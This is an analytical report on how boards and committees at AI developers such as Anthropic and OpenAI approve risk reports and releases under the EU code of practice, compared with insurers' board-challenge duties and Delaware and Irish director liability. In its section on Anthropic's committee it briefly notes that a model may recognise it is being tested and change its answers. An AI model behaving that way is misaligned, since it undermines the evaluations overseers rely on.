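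The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the signatories are small companies to which the safety and security chapter probably doesn't apply, since the chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk.

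A developer that has not signed the Code must still evaluate its models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and limit systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It must show the Commission that it does so by "alternative adequate means". Article 55 does not mention boards or committees. Recital 114 gives accountability and governance processes as an example of good risk management. Recitals are explanatory passages in the Act, and Commitment 8 cites this one as part of its legal basis. The AI Office could therefore ask a non-signatory who is accountable for its systemic risks, but could not insist on a risk committee merely because the Code describes one. The Code is the benchmark that the Commission has endorsed, so a non-signatory should probably expect the AI Office to compare its arrangements with the Code.

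These distinctions have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. Martino Lena explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

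### Is the Code weaker or more precise?

The table below sets the duties for an ORSA beside those for a Model Report.

| | Insurer's ORSA | Signatory's Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Source and force | EU law requires the assessment; EIOPA's "comply or explain" guidelines contain the board's duty to steer and challenge it | Article 55 requires risk assessment; the voluntary Code contains the duties of the management body |
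| Object approved | The ORSA policy, the process and results, and the capital plans | Whatever the company's procedures cover; for smaller companies, the Framework assessment as an example |
| Who approves | The board (AMSB) | Whoever the company's procedures name |
| Duty to challenge | The AMSB should challenge the results | No named person or body; a healthy culture allows challenge |
| Independence | Risk and actuarial staff report freely to the AMSB, which in some companies consists of executives | The executive who monitors risk does not run research or product; directors with a supervisory role or another independent body oversee the processes |
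| Record | A file that includes the board's challenge; the supervisor can ask for it | An account of the decision to proceed, which goes to the AI Office; a record of other key decisions, on request |

The rows on approval and challenge support the view that the Code is weaker. Supervisors expect an insurer's board to look at the ORSA, but a developer might comply fully with the Code even if its directors never looked at a Model Report.

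The legal difference is smaller than it seems, though, because the insurance board's duty to challenge the assessment also rests on guidance. Only the board's approval of the ORSA policy has a firmer legal basis, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

In some companies, the Code also gives non-executives more to do than the ORSA rules do. If a two-tier insurer's AMSB is its management board, its supervisory board may have no part in the ORSA. A two-tier AI company that uses the Code's standard arrangement would have to give oversight to a committee of its supervisory board or to another independent body, and someone would have to report to that body on whether the risk processes are adequate.

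With every new Model Report, the AI Office also receives an account of how the company decided to proceed, which an insurance supervisor would have to request.

The Code is more precise about who does the work and who oversees it, but vaguer about who makes the final decision. If directors are meant to test a report's conclusion before the company acts on it, that vagueness matters more than the precision, and the Code is weaker on this point. A developer can partly fix this by requiring board approval of the Framework in its governance procedures. The Framework would then not be confirmed until the directors had approved it, and the company would need their approval at least two weeks before launching a model. For the Model Report, the developer would also have to make board approval a condition of the launch, because the Code sets no deadline for confirming the report's first version.

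## Who approves risk reports at AI companies?

The Code leaves the approval of Model Reports to each company's own procedures, so practice differs between developers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two people in management normally make the decision on risk reports and inform the board afterwards. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt the release. Management at both companies can usually make these decisions without a board vote.

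### How a report travels through Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, described the same approval rules in late October. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models and some that only its staff use. It covers the models' capabilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk.

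A Risk Report differs from the Model Report that the Code requires. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published for California's AI safety law, so it may approve its Model Reports differently from its Risk Reports. In some ways a Risk Report is closer to an ORSA than a Model Report is, because it appears regularly, covers the whole company and looks back at earlier decisions.

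At Anthropic, the company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any model development or release that depends on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

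Through the internal comments, directors can read an engineer's objection, for example that a test ended too early, without relying on management's summary. Insurance rules protect risk and actuarial staff for a similar reason. But Anthropic's board sees such objections only after management has decided, and the policy does not list the outsiders' comments among the papers the board receives.

The policy is unclear about what happens if the two decision-makers disagree. Its wording suggests that both must approve, so either could block a plan. However, the scaling officer is an employee, and the policy has no rule on who can dismiss them. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, settles questions of interpretation and approves relevant development and release decisions. The board has a few checks on the officer. It receives quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy, and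 staff can take a complaint about the officer to at least one director.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, so approving a report is different from approving a launch. If a report comes out on 1 March and the company launches a somewhat better model on 1 May, the next report may not appear until 1 September. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, but sets no approval steps for that analysis. A board could therefore vote on every Risk Report without voting on the launch of a particular model.

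### When the board and the Trust must approve

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic defines this as arguing that the risks from its systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

A hypothetical example shows how much this argument can change a conclusion. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack would be 1% if no advanced models existed, and 1.5% if Anthropic's new model were the only one. The model then adds half a percentage point. But if competitors' models have already raised the chance to 1.4%, and Anthropic's would raise it to 1.5%, it adds only a tenth of a point. The total risk is 1.5% in both cases, but Anthropic's share of it looks much smaller in the second.

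It makes sense to involve directors at this point. A company that argues this way accepts high risk because others would create most of it anyway, and engineers have no special authority on whether that reason is good enough. The report must also cover how competitors' models and safeguards compare, what the company gains by continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation, all of which directors can question without running a test.

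But the exception has a gap. Anthropic must add this material to the report when it considers the industry-wide risk high and bases its decision "partly" on a marginal analysis, but the board and the Trust vote only if the analysis plays a "major role". A comparison with competitors could therefore support a decision without either body's approval. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major, and the scaling officer makes the judgement calls on how to apply the policy.

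The rule also gives management a reason to argue that risk is low in absolute terms. A report that reaches this conclusion needs neither of the two additional approvals required when a report openly relies on competitors' behaviour, even if its tests were weak. Directors may find such a report harder to question, and they have no vote on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the version that introduced Risk Reports, considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

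### The Trust's other powers

According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained three powers on 29 April 2026. It can request an outside review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report, it must approve the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings.

The reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with almost nothing removed. They assess whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning holds up, explain any disagreement with its main claims, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings and cannot stop them from criticising the company, although they must not disclose its confidential information.

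For trustees or directors who lack the expertise to judge a test, this is probably the most useful power in the policy. Its weakness is timing, because reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, when management would ordinarily have already made its decision. Anthropic wants outside reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

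An outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The board and the Trust can each declare, without management's agreement, that the public version leaves out too much.

The policy gives the Trust no power to halt an ordinary release, and the rights it does give the Trust are not very secure. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The board could therefore remove, without the Trust's consent, its right to approve certain reports or its right to request reviews.

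The main protection the Trust offers is its influence over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. A special class of shares generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts that majority at four of seven seats. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

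Electing a majority is a slow way to influence a launch. Trustees who oppose a launch would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The directors might not have had the votes this autumn. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October and the chief executive could break a tied vote. If the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three, the chief executive would have won. This was before the share offering, for which Anthropic proposed a new charter.

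The Trust's position may also depend on staff, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Outside investors can do little to defend the Trust. Sharma explains that they can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of votes for a year and keep that holding throughout the case. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

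The share-offering documents also describe a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety and security. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Before each release, an internal team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

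### How OpenAI divides the decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers both California's law and the Code. For the Code, it is a public summary of the company's full Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, makes recommendations that inform the justification in a Model Report. The summary does not identify who writes or approves the report, though the full version may.

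It is clearer who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's new document refers readers to an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, for details. Under that policy, as Stokel-Walker describes it, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and so can reject the group's advice.

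The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation sits above the chief executive. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business, it signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that sets out the committee's powers. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. It can therefore stop a release because it finds the evidence unconvincing or the threshold too lenient, without having to show that management broke a rule.

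This power probably has a firmer basis than the Trust's rights under Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI presumably can't rewrite an agreement with a state official on its own. How the committee uses the power still depends on its independence. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

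A right to halt a release is also weaker than a right to approve it, because the company can go ahead unless the directors act in time. The committee therefore needs early notice of a planned launch and access to the evidence. The public summary states that the committee will receive material updates to the Framework but does not mention sending it Model Reports.

The company also has to be able to afford a halt. Sharma, who has written a book on boards and AI, suggests that before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including the continuing computing bills and the broken promises to customers. He also suggests that anyone who overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release. Either step would give directors something concrete to check.

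### What the Irish board can see and stop

For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk to a third body, the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited. The subsidiary is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code.

OpenAI presents material updates to its Framework to the Irish directors "for oversight", as it does to the committee. This is the directors' only stated source of information. The section of the Framework on these updates has "approval" in its heading but does not specify who approves them. It describes who may propose an update, assigns management of the process to the legal department, and commits OpenAI to publicly explaining a material change within 30 days. It does not specify whether the directors see the change before it takes effect.

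In practice the directors probably see more, because a subsidiary responsible for compliance would struggle to do its job without access to the Model Reports. But a finished report contains the results its authors selected. To challenge it, the directors might need the full test results, the advisory group's recommendation and any dissenting views, and the public summary does not guarantee them access to any of these. If the specialists work mainly for the parent company, the directors also depend on its cooperation to get answers.

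OpenAI does not say that the Irish board can stop a release. Directors of the company that provides a model in the EU could presumably refuse to offer it there, at least legally. But the parent could still launch it in the United States, and an attacker there could use it against a hospital in Dublin. A parent company can also normally replace a subsidiary's directors. The Irish board may therefore be able to keep the subsidiary from breaking EU rules, but it has much less control over the risk from the model.

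### Both chains against the two standards

The table compares the published procedures. It treats Anthropic's exception separately because it changes who decides.

| | Anthropic, ordinary Risk Report | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Internal experts | Internal experts | The public summary names no author; the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations |
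| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with approval from both the board and the Trust | On a release, the chief executive or a delegate; for the Model Report, the summary names no approver |
| Who receives what | The board and the Trust get the decision, report and internal comments afterwards; at least 200 employees get the unredacted report | The board and the Trust get the report for approval | The Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee get material Framework updates |
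| Who can stop a release | Chief executive and scaling officer; the board only through its general authority over management | The board or the Trust can also block the plan by withholding approval | Chief executive or delegate; Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic's ordinary procedure falls short of the standard for the ORSA, which the board should steer, challenge and approve. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy that governs the reports, much as an insurer's board approves its ORSA policy, but then has no required role until management has decided. In October 2024, Anthropic chose not to have the board approve tests in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often to make this practical. That is a fair reason for directors not to approve individual tests, but they could still choose which dangers the company must examine and how cautious it should be when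 the results are unclear.

The exception is much closer to insurers' board approval, because two bodies outside management must approve the report before the company can rely on it. Risk Reports appear at most about four times a year, so timing would not prevent Anthropic from requiring this approval for all of them.

OpenAI's arrangement also has weaker approval requirements than an ORSA, since no published rule requires a board to approve a Model Report. But it provides more power to intervene, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch directly, while rejecting an ORSA does not stop a product.

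Measure 8.1 is more about separating roles than about approval. Anthropic's safety and risk committee fits the Code's standard arrangement for oversight. The scaling officer's role fits less well, because Anthropic's policy does not bar the officer from also running research or product development. For assurance, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right, and the policy does not require the reviewer to report to the board.

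OpenAI's difficulty is that its Irish board has the formal EU oversight role but no stated power to halt a release. The foundation's committee has that power, but OpenAI states no EU role for it. A subsidiary's board could count as a suitable supervisory body, but OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether the Irish board's members are independent of the group's management. If they are mostly executives, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why the foundation's committee doesn't have the EU role instead. The summary also doesn't name the executives who own and monitor systemic risk, though the full Framework may.

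The Code lets Google, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI each choose different approvers, and it does not bind Meta, which has not signed. The public has to judge these companies mostly by what they choose to publish. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company governs itself when the law requires so little disclosure.

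## What must individual directors know, and what do they risk personally?

The law requires an insurer's directors to be competent, and supervisors can remove those who are not. In Britain and Ireland, regulators can also fine an insurer's senior people for failures in the areas they are responsible for. Directors of AI companies face no such competence test. Under ordinary company law, their liability depends mainly on whether the board had a way of hearing about serious risks, and much less on whether its members understood what they heard.

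### The fitness test for insurers

Article 42 of the Solvency II Directive requires the people who run an insurer to be "fit and proper". A person is fit if their qualifications, knowledge and experience are adequate for sound and prudent management, and proper if they have integrity and a good reputation. The requirement covers directors, the senior managers who take major decisions, and the people in charge of key functions such as risk management.

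Article 258 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires directors to have, as a group, the skills and experience to oversee the business, but each director needs only what their own tasks require. According to EIOPA's *Fit and proper requirements*, which reproduces Article 273, an insurer considers a person's actuarial or accounting skills "where relevant", so not every director must be an actuary.

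Guideline 11 of EIOPA's governance guidelines lists the fields the board should know collectively: insurance and financial markets, business strategy and the business model, the system of governance, financial and actuarial analysis, and regulation. One director with long experience of actuarial reports could probably cover the actuarial part for the whole board. The others would still need to follow the discussion, because they approve the ORSA together.

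The insurer first checks that its directors are fit for their posts, then notifies the supervisor, which makes its own assessment. EIOPA does not require the supervisor to approve an appointment in advance, though countries may require notification before the appointment takes effect. Some supervisors may treat an appointment as approved if they have not objected within a fixed period. If a supervisor concludes, with adequate justification, that someone is unfit, it can tell the insurer not to appoint that person or to find a replacement. The judgement depends on the post, so someone who fails as chair of one insurer might pass as an ordinary director of another.

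Insurers complained about how much information they had to send for these checks. EIOPA replied that poor-quality managers were the most common problem in past insurer failures. That is a reason to check competence, but it does not show that the checks catch the people who later cause trouble.

The most useful standard for AI companies is in a guideline on outsourcing. If an insurer hires another company to do its actuarial work, someone at the insurer must know enough to challenge the results. EIOPA explains that this person does not need the same qualifications as the people doing the work. A director reading a Model Report is in much the same position, since specialists have done the testing and the director must judge whether to rely on it.

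### What the 2025 directive adds

From 30 January 2027, the amending directive moves the requirement of collective knowledge into the Solvency II Directive itself. The new Article 40 requires board members to have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience between them "at all times", so an insurer that loses its only director with actuarial experience would have to fill the gap promptly.

Insurers will also have to review regularly whether the board is adequately composed and works effectively. They must tell the supervisor why a director or senior manager has changed, which could alert it to someone who left after a dispute over risk. Article 42 will expressly let supervisors require the removal of an unfit person.

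Larger insurers must generally appoint four different people to run risk management, actuarial work, compliance and internal audit, so directors who doubt one specialist's account can ask another. Boards will also need a diversity policy with targets for gender balance. EIOPA's *Guidelines on the notion of diversity for the selection of members* (2025) justify diversity partly by the broader knowledge and experience it brings.

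### Personal accountability in Britain and Ireland

Fitness rules decide who may hold a post. Britain and Ireland also have rules on what happens to the holder when something goes wrong.

Britain extended its Senior Managers and Certification Regime to insurers in December 2018. Chief executives, chief risk officers, chief actuaries and the chairs of important board committees need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the insurer must assign certain duties to named people. These duties have included performing the ORSA. If the insurer breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Other non-executive directors do not need this approval, but they must follow basic rules of conduct.

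In April 2018, TSB, a bank under the same regime, moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. A sister company had built the system and was to run it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed this supplier adequately, including by obtaining enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He was personally liable for failing to check whether the bank could rely on the specialists. However, he was an executive, and a similar case against a non-executive director would probably be harder to prove.

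In Ireland, the Central Bank must approve a person before they become a director of an insurer. The country's Senior Executive Accountability Regime has applied to executives of most insurers since July 2024 and to their non-executive directors since July 2025. Both groups must take reasonable steps to prevent their company from breaking financial services law in the area they are responsible for. The Central Bank can fine an individual up to €1 million and disqualify them from managing regulated firms, and it no longer has to prove a case against the company first.

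### What the Code leaves to company law

Measure 8.1 of the Code sets no knowledge requirement for the people who oversee systemic risk. But Appendix 3.4, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the teams that run the tests to have both technical expertise and knowledge of the risk in question. It gives a relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work as examples of suitable qualifications. So a virologist may have to explain a biological risk test to a committee whose members have never studied biology.

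Measure 8.2, on resources, covers oversight among other responsibilities, so the members of such a committee could reasonably ask for their own technical adviser if they recognised that they needed one.

The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines the management body as an organ appointed under national law. Directors' personal duties therefore come mainly from the law where the company is incorporated. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware.

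### The duty of oversight in Delaware

The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company after illegal payments to doctors cost it about $250 million. The court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them, but it made liability very hard to establish. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

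Two later cases show what this means for a company whose product can kill people. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products caused three deaths. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The company pointed out that it had food safety procedures and government inspections. The court said these did not amount to board oversight, and that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It let the shareholders' case proceed.

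In its 2021 *Boeing* decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim to proceed after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors had no regular process for discussing it, and they treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. That term was negotiated, as no court had ruled that the directors had to have such expertise.

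These cases apply quite easily to an AI company, because the risk of catastrophic misuse of a model is at least as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. If a board never scheduled a discussion of model safety, its directors would be exposed to liability. A committee that meets regularly, receives reports and keeps minutes removes most of that exposure.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and advisers. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert competence of the person reporting, and the company must have chosen that person with reasonable care. This gives directors a reason to ask who did a test, though it does not require them to understand how the test worked.

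### A wrong conclusion after a proper process

Suppose a developer's staff tell the board that a new model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. The board's safety committee, which has met every quarter, asks how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous answers and reads a report from an outside evaluator who agrees with the staff. The board approves the release. Six months later, an attacker uses the model in a way the tests missed and kills people.

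The directors would almost certainly not be liable under *Caremark*, because they had and used a reporting system and relied on people with relevant expertise. In *Citigroup* (2009), a Delaware court dismissed claims that directors should have recognised the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because the oversight duty does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Even if the committee had been careless, its members would probably not owe damages, because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so.

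A few changes to the facts would weaken the directors' position:

- The outside evaluator warned that the tests probably understated the danger, and the directors read the warning and did nothing.
- The company asked its cybersecurity team to judge the biological risk, and the directors knew that the team had no biologists.
- Managers told the committee about safety only when they chose to.

In the first case, a court could infer that the directors consciously ignored a warning. The second undermines their right to rely on the experts, but they might still avoid damages if a court found only carelessness. The third resembles Blue Bell. The directors could face any of these claims even if they could not have found the flaw in the test themselves.

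The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders sue on its behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The victims of the attack would need a different legal claim, probably against the developer itself. Delaware law therefore encourages directors to build a good process but gives outsiders little assurance that the process reaches the right answer.

### Whose interests OpenAI's directors may consider

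When directors of OpenAI's commercial company decide on safety and security, its charter requires them to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes this unusual additional rule. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, and Delaware's general rule for such companies is that directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

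Under the rule, a director cannot cite lost revenue to defend a hasty release based on weak evidence. But the rule does not require directors to know more about the evidence. A director who sincerely believes that an early release serves humanity could comply and still be wrong about the risk. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security. For example, the computing budget for tests might count, or it might be an ordinary business matter.

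Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with this rule because of its recent safety incidents. Those incidents are weak evidence of noncompliance, because they could result from poor judgement as well as from a forbidden motive. The rule may also be hard to enforce. Shareholders can sue directors, but ordinary investors have little reason to defend a rule that excludes their financial interests. The foundation can replace the directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the rule, can press for compliance.

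Directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards must take yearly training on their duties to each organization. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. This should help directors see which interests they have to serve in each decision, but it is legal training and would not teach them to interpret safety test results.

### The directors of an Irish subsidiary

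The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, have duties under Ireland's Companies Act 2014. They must act in good faith in what they consider the company's interests, and they generally may not give up their independent judgement. They may take the parent's wishes into account, but the parent's approval would be a poor defence if they had asked no questions.

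Section 228 of the act also requires a director to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonable person who has both the knowledge expected in that position and the knowledge the director actually has. A machine learning researcher on the Irish board would therefore have to notice more than a lawyer on the same board. This is fair, but it means experts take on more personal risk by joining.

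Directors' personal risk is probably small in practice. A fine under the AI Act would fall on the company that provides the model. That company could sue its directors for the loss, but its parent company controls it and would rarely want to sue people for following the group's plans. A court may also excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

### Who sits on the AI boards

The table compares the public careers of the AI companies' directors with the insurers' list of fields, replacing the two insurance-specific fields with their nearest equivalents for an AI developer. It covers the board of OpenAI's foundation, including its Safety and Security Committee, and the two named members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee.

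| Field | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and their uses (for insurance and financial markets) | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Neither member comes from AI research |
| Business strategy | Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell |
| Governance | Several directors who have run large companies | Both members |
| Testing models and estimating risk (for financial and actuarial analysis) | Kolter, Christiano | Narasimhan knows drug trials |
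| Regulation | Christiano, through government work | Narasimhan in medicine; Liddell in government |

Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano joined the committee in 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. If the committee had to pass a fitness test for technical knowledge, these two members' expertise would probably be enough.

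Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself, "as a Senior Technical Advisor", from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. That is his title at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, so the footnote most plausibly restricts his work there. If it applied to the committee, he could hardly do the job the foundation appointed him to do. If it restricts only his government work, the committee can use his expertise, but the government can no longer have him evaluate any company's models.

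Christiano's appointment also seems to address an independence problem. In September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the restructuring terms required that, by late October, a second director besides Kolter sit only on the foundation's board. As an observer, Christiano appears to qualify. Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The report also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff. Without staff, Kolter and Christiano would have to find time to examine the evidence themselves.

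Anthropic's committee has more experience of running large organisations than of AI research. Narasimhan runs Novartis, which must show a regulator evidence of a product's safety before the product can reach patients. That experience is useful for asking what a trial left out. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and change its answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is an AI researcher and sits on the full board, but he also decides on the Risk Reports, so he cannot check them independently.

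### Do expert directors improve oversight?

Most of the research concerns banks and financial expertise, and its results are mixed. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of nearly 600 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. Banks whose boards had less financial and management experience tended to lose more in the financial crisis. The less experienced boards were concentrated in state-owned banks, which differed from private banks in other ways, so experience may explain only part of the difference in losses.

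Minton, Taillard and Williamson found almost the opposite among American banks in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014). Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. The study attributes this to the experts' support for risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Expertise can therefore make directors more comfortable with risks as well as better at spotting them.

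The type of expertise seems to matter. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) examined 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react to other kinds of financial expertise. These price changes measure investors' expectations, not how well the directors did their job. Still, the result suggests that a board looking for a director to question model tests should choose someone who knows how to test models over a general technology executive.

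Research on technology expertise mostly measures profit and growth. In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019), Weill and colleagues compared American companies with revenues above $1 billion. Those with at least three directors who understood digital technology had 38% higher revenue growth and 17% higher profit margins than the others. Fast-growing technology companies probably attract such directors in the first place, and growth is weak evidence of whether a board would stop a dangerous product.

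*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored about 70 American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, including the chief risk officer's standing and the risk committee's experience. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses during it. The score combines several features, so it can't show how much the directors' experience contributed.

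None of these studies covers AI companies. The experts in the American bank study served shareholders who stood to gain from risk, whereas the members of OpenAI's committee owe their duty to the mission alone. They should therefore have less reason to use their expertise to justify a risky release. Experts may still underestimate the dangers of a technology they have spent their careers building, and a legal duty does little to prevent that.

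## Has board challenge worked in insurance?

European supervisors gave boards a role in the ORSA partly because studies of failed insurers kept finding that poor management had led to the shortage of capital. Since the first full ORSAs in 2016, supervisors have found that most insurers have a reasonable process but that many boards are too passive in it. There is some evidence that ORSAs influence what insurers do, but very little on whether directors' questions are the reason.

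### Equitable Life and its actuary

The British insurer Equitable Life, a mutual owned by its policyholders, nearly collapsed in 2000 after its directors had depended for years on one technical expert. Until 1988 it sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, the rate at which a customer could turn savings into a yearly income on retirement. Market rates later fell below the guaranteed ones, which made the guarantees expensive.

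Equitable responded by paying a smaller final bonus to customers who used the guarantee. For example, a customer with savings of £100,000, including the bonus, would get an income of £10,000 a year at a guaranteed rate of 10%, or £8,000 at a market rate of 8%. If Equitable cut the bonus by £20,000 for anyone who chose the guaranteed rate, the remaining £80,000 at 10% would also buy £8,000 a year, so the guarantee would be worth nothing.

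Policyholders challenged this practice, and Equitable paid for a test case, according to The Geneva Association (2016), an insurance research body. Equitable won in the High Court but lost on appeal. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the directors had no discretion to pay these customers a lower bonus. The ruling left Equitable with a £1.5 billion liability, and about 800,000 people lost money, according to the news report *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*. On 8 December 2000 the company announced that it would stop taking new business, according to *Plotting the failure of the Equitable Life*.

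The British government asked a judge, Lord Penrose, to investigate, and he published his findings in March 2004. Roy Ranson had been both chief executive and chief actuary until 1997, so he produced the figures that directors needed to judge his own management. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, quotes Penrose's conclusion that the board "at no stage got fully to grips" with the company's finances. The directors' information was too fragmented and their collective skills were inadequate. The company had no effective arrangements for anyone to examine the actuarial reports in detail and explain them to the board.

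The company's finances were weak even before the court case. Penrose attributed this partly to its habit of crediting policies with more than it could afford, which led it to overpay customers from 1987 onwards. The non-executive directors argued that they lacked the actuarial skills to challenge management and had relied on the auditors, the regulators and the government's actuaries. The Independent reported that Penrose accepted some directors' evidence that they had not known about the bonus policy.

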